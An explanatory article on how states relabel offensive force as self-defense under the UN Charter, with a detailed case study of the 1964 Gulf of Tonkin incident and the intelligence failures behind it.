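# Offensive military action relabeled as self-defense to escape restrictions

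## What counts as self-defense, and how the label can be misused

Most rules that restrict armed force exempt self-defense. A state may not attack its neighbor, but it may fight back if the neighbor attacks, and soldiers ordered to hold their fire may still shoot back at someone shooting at them. Few governments or armies would accept a rule without this exemption, but the exemption also gives anyone who wants to attack a reason to call the attack defensive. Relabeling here means describing a restricted action as an exempt one, either knowingly or by stretching the exempt category until the action fits.

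Every case of this kind involves a restriction, an exemption for self-defense, and someone who decides which of the two applies to an action. Very often, the party that wants to use force makes that decision.

The arrangement appears at three levels. Between states, the restriction is the United Nations Charter's ban on force, and the government that uses force is also the first to classify it. Within a military operation, the restriction comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a unit when it may fire and whose permission it needs. Commanders keep a right of unit self-defense, which requires no permission. Under American rules, this right covers responses to shots already fired and to hostile intent, meaning a judged threat of imminent force.

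The newest level is the autonomous weapon, a system that selects and fires on targets without a human decision about each one. One way to limit such a system is an engagement cap, which sets how many times it may carry out a decision to fire on a target in a given period without new human approval. Suppose a ship's system is allowed ten engagements an hour. If fifty missiles arrive at once, the crew will not want it to stop at ten, so whoever drafts the cap has a good reason to add a defensive exemption, a clause that excludes engagements classed as defensive from the count. Either the system's software or the people who configured it then determine which engagements count toward the cap.

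The levels can overlap, as when a decision made aboard one ship becomes a state's legal claim. On 18 July 2019 Iranian drones approached the USS Boxer, an American amphibious ship, in the Strait of Hormuz, and forces aboard destroyed at least one of them. Two weeks later the United States reported the episode to the UN Security Council as an act "in the self-defence of United States forces", without citing the Charter (Sievers and Daws, *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council*, 2019).

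### Articles 2(4) and 51

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. The two exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council under Chapter VII and self-defense under Article 51. Only self-defense lets a government use force without first getting anyone's approval.

States relabeled military action before the UN Charter, but self-defense became the useful label only with the Charter in 1945. *Self-Defence as a Justification for War* (Chinkin and Kaldor, 2017) points out that self-defense had little legal significance in the nineteenth century, when war itself was a lawful instrument of policy. States that wanted to avoid the consequences of declared war, such as the rules on neutrality, called their operations reprisals or acts of necessity.

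Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves an "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. Self-defense is collective when other states help the one under attack, as a coalition did for Kuwait after Iraq invaded it in 1990. The right to seek that help belongs to the attacked state. The right of self-defense lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and states must immediately report to the Council any action they take in self-defense.

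An armed attack triggers the right of self-defense. The Charter does not define the term, but it is narrower than "force" in Article 2(4). In the Oil Platforms case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reserved the term for the gravest forms of force. In the earlier Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack if the scale and effects are large enough, but that giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not. Small border skirmishes probably do not qualify either, even when people die in them.

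A state can therefore suffer unlawful force without having the right to respond with force. The argument for this gap is that it keeps small incidents from growing into wars. Chinkin and Kaldor also relay the opposite view, that the distinction is confused and that any deliberate use of lethal force on another state's territory should count as an armed attack. Crimea in 2014 is a difficult case for the narrow reading of "armed attack". Russian troops were already there under a basing treaty, and they secured the peninsula by a show of force rather than by fighting. If that was not an armed attack, Ukraine could not lawfully have used force against them to hold its own territory.

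The gap also gives a state that has suffered several small attacks a reason to present them as one large one, and some authorities accept that a series of minor attacks can add up to an armed attack. When the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Iraq in January 2020, it told the Security Council that it was responding to "an escalating series of armed attacks" by Iran and militias that Iran supported. *Reporting to the Security Council Pursuant to Article 51* (2020), on the companion site to Sievers and Daws's handbook *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, includes this wording in a table of such letters. In the same letter, the United States listed deterring further attacks as one of its aims, which is a looser purpose than stopping an attack.

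### Necessity, proportionality and imminence

Even after an armed attack, force used in self-defense must be necessary and proportionate. These conditions come from customary law and the ICJ's judgments, since neither word appears in Article 51. According to Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained* (2026), necessity means that force must be required to repel or prevent an armed attack, and proportionality means that the response must stay within what the threat calls for. A government that occupied a province in response to an attack that took one of its patrol boats would fail the proportionality condition, even though the attack was real.

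Imminence concerns timing, and the test for it goes back to an incident in 1837. During a rebellion in Canada, an American ship called the Caroline was carrying supplies to the rebels. British forces seized the ship in American waters and sent it over Niagara Falls, and at least one person died. In later correspondence, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

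Britain accepted the formula, and it became the standard statement of when a state may act in self-defense under customary law. But Britain maintained that its men had met the test in attacking the Caroline, and the two governments continued to disagree about that. Most later disputes have also been about whether an attack met the test, rather than about the test itself.

Read literally, the formula rules out force wherever diplomacy, a warning or a blockade might still have worked. An operation planned by staff officers over several months is also hard to reconcile with "no moment for deliberation". The formula fits a decision to shoot down a missile thirty seconds from a ship better than it fits most decisions that governments make. The main dispute over the strikes on Iraq in 1981 and on Iran in 2025 and 2026 is whether the Charter left any room for anticipatory self-defense, meaning force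 used before an imminent attack lands. Preventive force, which is aimed at a threat that may arise later and is not imminent, fails even Webster's formula.

### Four ways in which the label can be wrong

A claim of self-defense can be wrong because the alleged facts are false, because the facts are true but the definition of self-defense has been stretched to cover them, because someone deliberately created the need for defense, or because the actor was honestly mistaken. The distinction matters because evidence that would reveal one of these problems often doesn't reveal another.

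Self-defense claims based on false facts are the simplest misuse to describe. A government reports an attack that never took place, as the Johnson administration did after the second reported incident in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964. The stated reason is a pretext if the speaker knows that it is false or that it is not the real reason. The relevant evidence is factual, such as ships' logs, intercepted messages, and records of when doubts reached the decision-makers.

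Records of what happened cannot settle whether a state has stretched the meaning of self-defense, because both sides may accept every fact. The best-known example is the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which holds that a state may use force against an armed group in another country without that country's consent if its government will not or cannot stop the group's attacks. The United States relied on this doctrine in September 2014 when it began bombing the Islamic State group (ISIL) in Syria. ISIL's attacks on Iraq were real, and Iraq had asked for help. The open question was whether these facts allowed the use of force in Syria over the Syrian government's objections.

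States took very different positions on the doctrine at a meeting Mexico convened in February 2021, according to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025). Australia endorsed it without further conditions. Austria wanted a cross-border element and a host state that had either harbored or substantially supported the group or lost effective control of the area. China held that force requires the host state's consent. Mexico rejected the doctrine outright. In a position paper later circulated at the UN, Mexico (2025) argued that the terms are vague, that the state that wants to use force applies them to its own case, and that they don't require a link between the group's attack and the state whose territory is bombed.

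Defenders of broad readings also have a serious argument, which Chinkin and Kaldor summarize: the Charter's drafters had invasions by armies in mind, terrorism and nuclear weapons have changed the problem, and a constitutional text should not be read as a "suicide pact". States that stretch the definition can therefore be sincere. Their reading can even become law, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take into account any practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what a treaty means. Mexico argues that no such agreement exists, and that states did not consent by staying silent if they never saw the letters or lacked the staff to answer them.

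Some claims stretch the idea of self-defense much further. On 2 September 2025, the United States struck a vessel in the Caribbean that it said was trafficking drugs. President Trump justified the strike to Congress as self-defense, saying that some states in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. Even if everything he reported about the boat was correct, smuggling would be hard to describe as an armed attack. Just Security notes that one of the academics who questioned this and other recent claims has argued in favor of the unwilling-or-unable doctrine.

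A manufactured occasion is harder to detect because the event the government cites did happen, but the government arranged it. The clearest recent example is the letter Russia sent to the Security Council on 24 February 2022, the day its army invaded Ukraine. The letter referred to Article 51 and included the speech Vladimir Putin had given that morning. In the speech, Putin invoked Article 51 together with treaties of mutual assistance between Russia and the Donetsk and Luhansk "people's republics", two separatist entities in eastern Ukraine that Russia had recognized as states three days earlier.

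Russia's claim of self-defense depended on its recognition of the separatist entities in eastern Ukraine as states. Until then, Russia itself had described the fighting there as a conflict inside Ukraine, and a government that fights separatists on its own territory is not attacking another state. After the recognition, Russia could describe the same shelling along the same front line as an armed attack by Ukraine on two neighboring states, which could then ask Russia for help as an ally. Russia had already spent months massing troops at the border.

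The fighting in the Donbas was real and had killed some 14,000 people since 2014, most of them in the first two years. Putin also argued in the speech that NATO's expansion threatened Russia itself. But the claim fails even if one grants that the two entities were states. Neither was a member of the UN, and Article 51 refers to attacks on members. Sending columns toward Kyiv, hundreds of kilometers from the front, also went far beyond what defending the Donbas required.

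Russia vetoed a draft resolution in the Security Council on 25 February 2022, and the matter passed to the General Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly adopted resolution ES-11/1 by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. It deplored Russia's aggression as a violation of Article 2(4) and demanded a withdrawal. It also deplored the preparatory step, Russia's 21 February decision on the status of the two regions, and demanded its reversal. The resolution was not binding, and Russia stayed in Ukraine.

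Honest mistakes need separate treatment because they are not relabeling. On 3 July 1988, during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's systems had shown the aircraft climbing while men in the control room reported that it was descending. Everything suggests that they believed what they reported.

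It is hard for outsiders to tell a mistaken claim of self-defense from a lie, because in both cases the claimed attack did not happen. The difference is what the decision-makers knew and how hard they checked. Some cases fall in between, as when officials stop looking for contrary evidence once they have the answer they want. The law also treats sincerity differently for states and individuals. In the Oil Platforms case, the ICJ applied a strict and objective test of necessity, which leaves a state little room to argue that it acted in good faith. Military lawyers generally judge a sailor or soldier by what was reasonable given the information available at the time.

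A single self-defense claim can also be flawed in more than one way. Russia manufactured the occasion for its claim and stretched the category of self-defense to cover it. Putin's allegation of genocide in the Donbas raises the further question of whether the facts were false.

### Reports to the Security Council

Article 51 contains one check on this misuse, a duty to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council. In practice, a state sends a letter to the council's president, and the UN publishes it. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that the absence of a report may be one sign that the state was not itself convinced it was acting in self-defense.

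States now invoke the article often. Mexico counted at least 78 invocations between 2021 and its letter of 10 January 2025, or about twenty a year. The table on the handbook site has 35 numbered entries from October 2008 to January 2020, or about three a year. The two counts can't be combined into one series, because Mexico didn't list the 78 or say what it counted as an invocation. But the increase is probably real, since Sievers and Daws had already found more reports of self-defense between 2001 and 2019 than in the 55 years before.

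The quality of the letters varies a great deal. For the bombing of ISIL in Syria, the United States set out Iraq's request, the threat and its legal theory, while Britain and France offered little beyond the fact that they were acting. In July 2025 Thailand and Cambodia both wrote about clashes on their border, and only Thailand cited Article 51. India sent no formal letter about its operation in Pakistan in May 2025, although its officials had used the language of self-defense in public. Promptness varies too. The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) covers combat operations against Iran that had begun on 28 February. (The date alone does not prove that the Council heard nothing sooner.)

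Nobody has the job of judging the letters. They do not trigger a meeting, and Sievers and Daws found that the Council has no set practice for reviewing them or deciding whether a claim is valid. A Mexican delegate questioned whether the Council did anything with them "beyond acting as a filing office". By Mexico's count, ten letters went undiscussed in 2020, seven in 2021, one in 2022 and four in 2023. The lower recent numbers don't necessarily mean that the Council is examining more claims, because a letter drops out of the count once its subject comes up at a meeting, even if no one there examines the legal claim.

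The Council does sometimes take a position. In Resolution 2817, of 11 March 2026, it condemned Iran's attacks on Jordan and six Gulf states and reaffirmed those states' right of self-defense. Russia and China abstained, objecting that the text ignored the American and Israeli strikes that came first.

Other states can respond to the letters only if they can find them, and Mexico complains that this is hard even though the letters are public. It says that the UN does not circulate them to all members, that people can find them in the UN's document system only if they already know what to search for, and that the Repertoire, the official digest of Council practice, often fails to list them in time. Since 2022 Mexico has repeatedly asked the UN's Special Committee on the Charter to take up the subject, and Brazil joined as a sponsor in February 2025. In their working paper, which the UN printed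 with the committee's 2025 report, the two states ask how much detail a state's report of self-defense needs, whether it must come before the use of force or can follow, and what it means when the Council does nothing.

The sponsors promised not to discuss specific cases, but some delegations still doubted that the committee was the right place for the topic, according to the United Nations' *Draft report* (2025). They argued that peace and security are the Council's responsibility, that informal Council meetings already address the topic, and that the letters are already public on the UN website. The committee works by consensus, and Mexico says that the states blocking the item have all invoked the unwilling-or-unable doctrine themselves. Four years after the first of these requests, the United Nations (2026) still listed a revised version of the paper under the identification of new subjects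 in its document list for the February 2026 session. Just Security has suggested alternatives, including agreed guidelines on what a report should contain and a public database that the UN secretariat would update as letters arrive.

The 78 invocations are not a count of abuses, or even a measure of abuse. Both sides of a clash often report acting in self-defense, as Iran and the United States did on 8 January 2020, and Cambodia and Thailand did a day apart in October 2008. At least one letter in such a pair may be sound. Allies also report the same operation separately. Of the 35 entries in the table, 13 are letters from eleven states about the campaign against ISIL in Syria, including three from the United Kingdom. Whether these are thirteen abuses, one or none depends on one's view of a single legal doctrine. Other letters describe ordinary defense, such as Syria's report in February 2018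 that it had fired on Israeli warplanes in its own airspace.

The increase in self-defense reports may be partly good news, because a government that takes the duty to report seriously will write more letters than one that ignores it. Mexico links the increase to the ICJ's holding that reports carry weight as evidence. Mexico also says that at least thirteen states have reported actions since 2014 that went beyond Article 51, but it bases that judgment on its own strict reading, under which an armed group's attack justifies self-defense only if the law attributes the attack to a state.

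The count also leaves out uses of force that nobody reports. In January 2019 Israel's outgoing chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, told the New York Times that Israel had hit Iranian targets and Iran's proxies in Syria and Lebanon "thousands" of times without claiming responsibility. Sievers and Daws reviewed the reports in 2019 and found none from Israel between 2006 and August 2019.

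## The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 5 August 1964 American aircraft bombed naval bases and an oil depot in North Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson called the strikes an answer to a torpedo-boat attack on two American destroyers the night before, and two days later Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia. The torpedo-boat attack never happened. Johnson's claim of self-defense therefore rested on false facts, which is one of the four ways such a claim can be wrong. Enough documents survive to follow what officials believed from hour to hour, but historians still dispute how much of the false claim was error.

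### The coastal raids and the attack of 2 August

In early 1964 the United States was not openly at war with North Vietnam, but it had advisers in the South and, from January, a program of covert operations against the North called OPLAN 34A. The Department of Defense planned the program in four steps, from harassment up to aerial bombing, to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. South Vietnamese crews and some foreign mercenaries carried out the raids. Americans planned the raids, trained the crews and supplied the boats, but did not take part, so that the US government could deny involvement. Even so, *Encounters in the Tonkin Gulf* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) reports that each operation needed advance approval from the president, the secretary of state or the secretary of defense.

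The US Navy separately ran the Desoto patrols, in which destroyers sailed along the coast with a van of radio-interception equipment lashed to the deck. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001), the fullest account of how the two programs became entangled, National Security Agency (NSA) historian Robert Hanyok writes that the patrols and the raids had different managers and did not plan missions together, apart from warnings to the destroyers to stay clear of the raiding areas. But the American commander in South Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, had asked for intelligence on the defenses at the raiders' targets, and the Navy's orders for the next patrol followed from that request.

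On the night of 30–31 July, raiders shelled the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. The next morning the destroyer USS Maddox, arriving for its patrol, passed the raiders' boats on their way home. The destroyer's crew apparently knew nothing of the raid. The North Vietnamese tracked the ship for two days, and on the night of 1 August American stations intercepted a message from a naval base about a decision to "fight the enemy tonight". Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, took the Maddox out to sea and brought it back the next day.

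Three North Vietnamese torpedo boats chased the Maddox on the afternoon of 2 August. The naval command in Haiphong had sent an order not to fight by day, but Hanyok thinks the boats followed an attack order with a later time on it. The Maddox fired three warning shots at about 15:05, after Herrick had told the gunners to open fire if the boats came within 10,000 yards. The boats launched torpedoes and missed. Gunfire from the ship and jets from the carrier Ticonderoga damaged all three boats and killed four sailors on one. The Maddox had one bullet hole. The administration insisted that the North Vietnamese had fired first, although the Maddox had.

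Johnson did not retaliate. He suspected that a local commander had blundered, and he sent Hanoi a note warning of "grave consequences" if there were more "unprovoked" attacks. In private, his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, did not think this attack was unprovoked. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute quotes a tape from the morning after the attack, in which McNamara told Johnson about the raids: "There's no question but what that had bearing on it."

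### The night of 4 August

The Maddox resumed its patrol with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, under orders to destroy anyone who attacked. The raids also continued. On the night of 3–4 August, South Vietnamese boats fired 770 rounds at a radar station and a security post. Hanoi protested and accused the two destroyers of taking part.

At 18:15 local time on 4 August (Washington was eleven hours behind), a Marine interception unit at Phu Bai in South Vietnam sent an urgent warning of a possible naval operation against the patrol that night. Twenty-five minutes later it added that three boats had orders to "make ready for military operations". Herrick turned southeast, away from the coast, and reported at 19:40 that an attack was imminent. Both crews therefore expected torpedo boats before anything appeared on their screens.

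The night was dark and stormy, with waves up to six feet, and each ship had one radar out of order. Shortly after 20:00 the Maddox picked up contacts more than forty miles away, which never came closer than 27 miles. At 21:08 another appeared to the southwest, but pilots who flew to the spot found no boat. At 21:34 a contact appeared 9,800 yards to the east, closing at nearly 40 knots. Three minutes later, at 6,200 yards, it seemed to turn sharply, and officers aboard the Maddox took the turn for a torpedo launch. North Vietnamese boats normally launched torpedoes from less than 1,000 yards. At 21:40 Herrick reported that he had opened fire.

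For the next two hours the destroyers swerved to avoid torpedoes and fired at radar contacts that appeared from every direction and vanished after a few sweeps. The Turner Joy alone fired over 300 rounds. Sonar operators on the Maddox counted 26 torpedoes, while those on the Turner Joy heard none. North Vietnam had twelve torpedo boats with two torpedoes each, so its whole fleet could not have fired 26. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who spent more than ninety minutes flying low over the ships, saw no boats and no wakes except those of the destroyers. Herrick and his officers eventually worked out that the "torpedoes" were the noise of the ships' own propellers reflecting off the rudders during hard turns.

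A few sailors did report a torpedo wake, a searchlight or the cockpit lights of a boat, so Washington received eyewitness testimony both for and against an attack. The shooting stopped at about 23:35, or 12:35 p.m. in Washington. At 1:27 p.m. Washington time, Herrick reported that many of the contacts and torpedoes looked doubtful. His message ended, "Suggest complete evaluation before any further action taken." At 2:48 p.m. he reported that he was certain of the original ambush but found the rest confusing, and he proposed that aircraft look for wreckage in the morning.

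Johnson had already decided on a strike, and the State Department official William Bundy later recalled that the president was "in no mood for discussion". At around 4 p.m. McNamara asked Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, the head of US Pacific Command, whether there might have been no attack at all. Sharp conceded that there was a slight possibility and recommended waiting for something definite. McNamara left the strike order in place but held back the aircraft until Sharp could confirm the attack.

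The confirmation came from the NSA, which had translated a North Vietnamese message that read like a report after a battle. It described two American planes shot down and included the line "we sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". At 5:23 p.m. Sharp told the Pentagon that the message "pins it down better than anything so far", and McNamara released the strikes.

McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons for believing the attack had happened. Two were sailors' sightings of lights, two came from this one translation, and the fifth was Sharp's judgment, which also relied on the translation.

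### The strikes, the Security Council and Congress

Johnson announced the strikes on television shortly before midnight. Sixty-four sorties hit bases, boats and the oil depot at Vinh, and the United States lost two aircraft, with one pilot dead and another captured. Johnson said that attacks on American forces had to be met "not only with alert defense, but with positive reply". The distinction between defense and reply fits awkwardly with a claim of self-defense. The destroyers had been out of the supposed danger for about eleven hours when the aircraft took off, so even if the attack had been real, it would be unclear what the bombing was necessary to repel. The best answer is that a navy that attacks twice in three days will probably attack again, but that argument depends on the second attack having happened. In the Office of the Historian's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the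 National Security Council*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk calls the attack "unprovoked" but also gives the response another purpose, saying that it may be the signal Washington had been trying to send to Hanoi and Peking.

The United States wrote to the UN Security Council on 4 August, and the Council met the next afternoon. When the Soviet delegate asked for a day's delay, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, cited the duty to report acts of self-defense immediately, but the report the United States made was wrong.

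In *UN Ambassador Adlai Stevenson on the Gulf of Tonkin Incident*, Stevenson (1964) argued that North Vietnam's acts "make no sense whatsoever standing alone" and could be understood only as part of a larger pattern of aggression. CIA director John McCone had given the National Security Council a simpler explanation on 4 August. The U.S. Naval Institute article quotes him as saying that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively to our attacks on their offshore islands". McCone believed the second attack was real but did not consider it unprovoked. North Vietnam rejected the American complaint in a telegram of 19 August, which the United Nations published as a Security Council document.

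On 5 August, Johnson (1964), in *The Tonkin Gulf Incident*, told Congress of "further deliberate attacks" and asked for a resolution. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs recommended the text without amendment on 6 August, in a report submitted by its chairman, Morgan (1964), *Promoting the Maintenance of International Peace and Security in Southeast Asia*. Both houses passed the resolution nearly unanimously on 7 August, with only two senators, including Wayne Morse of Oregon, voting against it. Johnson signed it on 10 August.

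The resolution's preamble, reproduced in Alpha History's *The US Congress' Gulf of Tonkin Resolution (1964)*, declares that North Vietnam had "deliberately and repeatedly attacked" American ships in violation of the UN Charter. The resolution then allowed the president to take "all necessary measures to repel any armed attack" against American forces "and to prevent further aggression". Repelling an attack is ordinary self-defense, but the clause on further aggression set no limit of place, time or scale, and left the president to decide what counted. Senator Wayne Morse regarded the resolution as little more than a declaration of war, according to McGraw Hill's *The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution and the U.S. Senate Debate*. Congress never gave any other authority for the use of force in Vietnam.

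### How the intercepts went wrong

The Marines at Phu Bai had intercepted only the first part of a longer message. It did not mention the destroyers, an enemy or any target. The Vietnamese phrase they translated as "military operations", *hanh quan*, can also mean a march or a movement, which at sea could be a voyage. A Navy station at San Miguel in the Philippines translated the same message as an instruction about refueling and gave it a low priority, so the station's translation came out about two hours after the shooting stopped.

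Two of the three boats named in the warning, patrol craft T-142 and T-146, were looking after torpedo boats damaged on 2 August, and the third, T-333, was one of the damaged boats. At 21:40, as Herrick was reporting that he had opened fire, Phu Bai sent a second report that T-333 and another damaged boat were about to be towed away for repairs. That report should have cancelled the warning. Late that evening, at the end of a situation report, NSA analysts noted that none of the named boats seemed to have taken part and suggested that others might have come from the base at Quang Khe. Hanyok calculated that those boats would have had to cover about 180 nautical miles at nearly seventy miles an hour, 58 percent above their top speed. The type stationed at Quang Khe also carried no torpedoes.

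Hanyok found that the NSA had also joined two North Vietnamese messages to make the one that convinced Sharp, although the second had its own serial number. San Miguel had translated the first as a report that two "comrades" had been sacrificed, but the NSA's version changed the comrades to ships. The first message fitted the events of 2 August, when the North Vietnamese believed they had shot down planes and when men aboard one of the torpedo boats had been hurt. The second message did concern the night of 4 August, but it described aircraft falling into the sea, which were probably flares or star shells that observers had seen from the coast.

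The timing also did not fit a battle report. A North Vietnamese clerk had logged the first message for sending at 22:42, about an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Hanyok argues that its contents had already been written, encoded and transmitted once before reaching the station that sent it, so someone composed them at about the time the shooting started, or earlier. The NSA translation omitted the logging time, so readers in Washington saw only the time the agency issued the translation, hours after the supposed battle ended.

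Several analysts were unsure which day the message referred to. One linguist recalled that they settled the question with a mental "coin toss", and what decided it was that the message was intercepted during the hours of the reported battle. McNamara then used the message to prove that the attack had happened, even though the analysts had relied on the reported attack to date it.

Hanyok concludes that there was no attack mainly because American stations did not intercept the signals an attack would have produced. On 2 August they had picked up orders from shore, tracking reports on the Maddox and traffic between the boats. On 4 August they picked up none of this during the supposed battle, and no North Vietnamese radar either. Without radar, the boats would have had to find two fast ships at night, in heavy seas, more than a hundred miles out. One report that a shore base sent that evening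 placed the destroyers about eighty nautical miles from their actual position. On 6 August a North Vietnamese naval station summed up the week's fighting, describing the events of 2 August and the American strikes of 5 August but nothing in between.

Silence alone could not prove this, since a station can miss a transmission, but it is consistent with the pilots' reports, the sonar explanation and the known positions of the boats. The historian Edwin Moise, working largely from other documents, had reached the same conclusion in 1996, and McNamara accepted it in a 2003 documentary.

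### The dispute over motive

Hanyok's more serious charge is that the NSA kept nearly 90 percent of the relevant signals intelligence out of its summaries in the days after the attack and out of the chronology it completed in October 1964. By his count, the chronology used six of the 59 reports and translations that bore on 4 August, and all six suggested hostile intent. Some of the intelligence in the summaries had also changed in meaning. An order about what to do "when ((you)) meet the enemy" became the statement that an officer named Khoai "had met the enemy".

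In Hanyok's view, NSA staff believed in the attack, found that their evidence did not support it, and made "an active effort to make SIGINT [signals intelligence] fit the claim". He does not allege a conspiracy or manufactured evidence, and the U.S. Naval Institute article goes beyond his text when it says that he found intercepts "falsified". He also rejects the idea that the White House pressed the staff into it, because the participants firmly denied this.

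The study appeared in a classified journal in 2001, and senior officials tried to prevent its release. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), the New York Times reported that the officials feared comparisons with the intelligence used to justify the Iraq war. The National Security Agency released the study in late 2005.

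Within days, Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy and records, wrote a rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). Giles accepted that no attack had occurred but denied that anyone had skewed or withheld intelligence. He wrote that the agency had sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others as they came in, and that the doubt over "comrades" had reached Johnson. He argued that analysts were in no position to contradict men who said they were under fire, and that the October chronology was for internal historical use, with a very limited distribution. He also quoted McNamara telling senators in 1968 that intercepts were "not the deciding factor" in the strikes.

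Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, checked the transcript and found that the quoted words came from a friendly senator, Stuart Symington, who offered them to McNamara. McNamara agreed, and did say that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts. But according to the telephone records of 4 August, he waited for confirmation and released the strikes once Sharp had the translation. Hanyok also cited a memorandum of 31 August 1964 that proposed the chronology as a joint review with the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is hard to reconcile with its being an internal history. The expert who briefed Johnson had told him that the word "comrades" could mean two boats or two men. In Vietnamese it cannot mean boats, and checking the original text would have settled the matter. That text is now missing from the agency's archive.

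Hanyok and Giles are each right about a different stage. On 4 August, some contrary intelligence did reach officials. Sharp had seen the "comrades" version, which Hanyok says was one reason for his doubts, and the note that the named boats had not taken part was sent before the aircraft launched. Hanyok's statement that officials received only supporting material is therefore too strong for that day. The 90 percent figure also cannot explain the decision to strike, because many of the translations behind it did not exist until the NSA asked its stations for everything on 7 August. The figure is evidence about the agency's reporting in the following weeks, which Giles does not adequately explain. The analysts then had time and a growing number of contrary reports, yet the agency still told its readers on 6 August that the intercepts showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought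 a planned battle.

Honest error explains nearly everything about the night of 4 August. The crews had been warned of a possible attack, the weather was bad, their equipment was faulty, and a real attack had taken place two days earlier. Something similar happened on 18 September, when two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same gulf and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike but first ordered a daylight search, as Herrick had proposed in August. It found neither debris nor oil, and Johnson let the matter drop.

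The administration's motives are harder to determine. In June 1964 Bundy drafted a resolution that would let the president commit forces to any Southeast Asian country under communist threat and judge for himself how large the threat was. Johnson put it aside because he wanted to look moderate before the November election. The events of 4 August gave him an occasion to use it, and any hesitation would have helped his opponent, Barry Goldwater. When the resolution passed, Johnson joked that it was like Grandma's nightshirt because it "covers everything". A few days later he said of the second attack that the sailors "were just shooting at flying fish".

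Johnson's response to the real attack on 2 August suggests that he was not looking for a pretext, since he chose to play it down. His remark about flying fish came after the vote, and he may not have thought so on the night. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that the errors were not deliberate and that they compounded to support a conclusion that officials "were predisposed to believe". That explanation fits the evidence on the attack better than a lie does, but it does not excuse what came next. On 6 August, after the bombing and Stevenson's speech, the Pentagon sent its commanders an urgent request for proof of the second attack, of a kind "which will convince United Nations Organization".

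McNamara's answer to Morse on 6 August is very hard to defend as a mistake. Asked whether the coastal raids had provoked the North Vietnamese, McNamara said the Navy had "played absolutely no part in" any South Vietnamese actions and was not aware of them, "if there were any". Three days earlier he had described those actions to the president, with an estimate of the ammunition. The ships' crews may well not have known about the raids, and Herrick's probably did not on 31 July, but McNamara did. Officials falsely believed the second attack had happened and failed to test that belief, but the claim that the attacks were unprovoked was, at least from McNamara, a pretext in the strict sense.

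### Why Congress did not catch the error

The relevant restriction was the need for congressional authority for a wider war. Johnson ordered the strikes of 5 August without it, as presidents do when they say that American forces are under attack, but he went to Congress for authority to wage a long campaign. The report of a repeated attack turned a request for open-ended authority into a vote on whether to stand by sailors under fire. Congress had two days, and its information about both the attack and the raids came from the officials who wanted the resolution, so although Morse asked the right question, he could not check the answer.

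Many people in the CIA, the State Department, the Pentagon and the NSA had doubts and could have helped by speaking up, but they kept quiet. Ray Cline, a deputy director of the CIA, later said that they knew they were getting "bum dope" from the fleet but had been told to pass on the facts without commenting on the evidence. He also said that Johnson did not like uncertainty.

Congress also received incomplete intelligence when it later reviewed the incident. At Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings in February 1968, McNamara testified that "unimpeachable" intelligence proved the second attack. The signals intelligence given to the committee came from the NSA's October 1964 chronology, which included only six of the 59 reports. Many senators were still skeptical, but the committee published no conclusion. Congress repealed the resolution in 1970 without a finding on whether the attack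 had taken place. In 1972 the NSA's deputy director, Louis Tordella, conceded to the Foreign Relations Committee's chief of staff that the crucial intercept could refer to 2 August. Yet when another Senate committee asked in 1975, the NSA again drew on the chronology.

### Whether the attack of 2 August would have been enough

Hanyok remarks that if the administration had tied its resolution to the events of 2 August, it would at least have had a real incident to defend. The Maddox's crew had a good case for self-defense that day. Boats with orders to attack were approaching the ship at high speed. The crew fired warning shots first, but under a rule that permits fire in response to hostile intent, they did not have to wait for the boats to launch a torpedo.

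The same incident gives much weaker support for bombing North Vietnam, let alone for a war. The fight was over within the hour and did almost no damage, and commanders in Haiphong had tried to call it off. Johnson himself treated it as a matter a protest could settle. Under the International Court of Justice's later view that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, the incident arguably did not qualify.

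On the night of 30–31 July, South Vietnamese crews shelled two North Vietnamese islands in raids that Americans had planned, supplied and approved. Under the distinction the International Court of Justice later drew in the Nicaragua case, this looks closer to sending armed bands than to arming rebels. Washington could reply that North Vietnam was directing an insurgency in the South, and that South Vietnam was entitled to hit back with an ally's help. That is a serious argument, but the administration could hardly make it while denying the raids.

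None of this makes North Vietnam's attack on the Maddox lawful. The ship had not fired on the islands, and when the boats set out, the raid was over and the ship was steaming away from Hon Me, so the boats were not repelling an attack. Hanoi's best defense is that it made an honest mistake about who the Maddox was working with.

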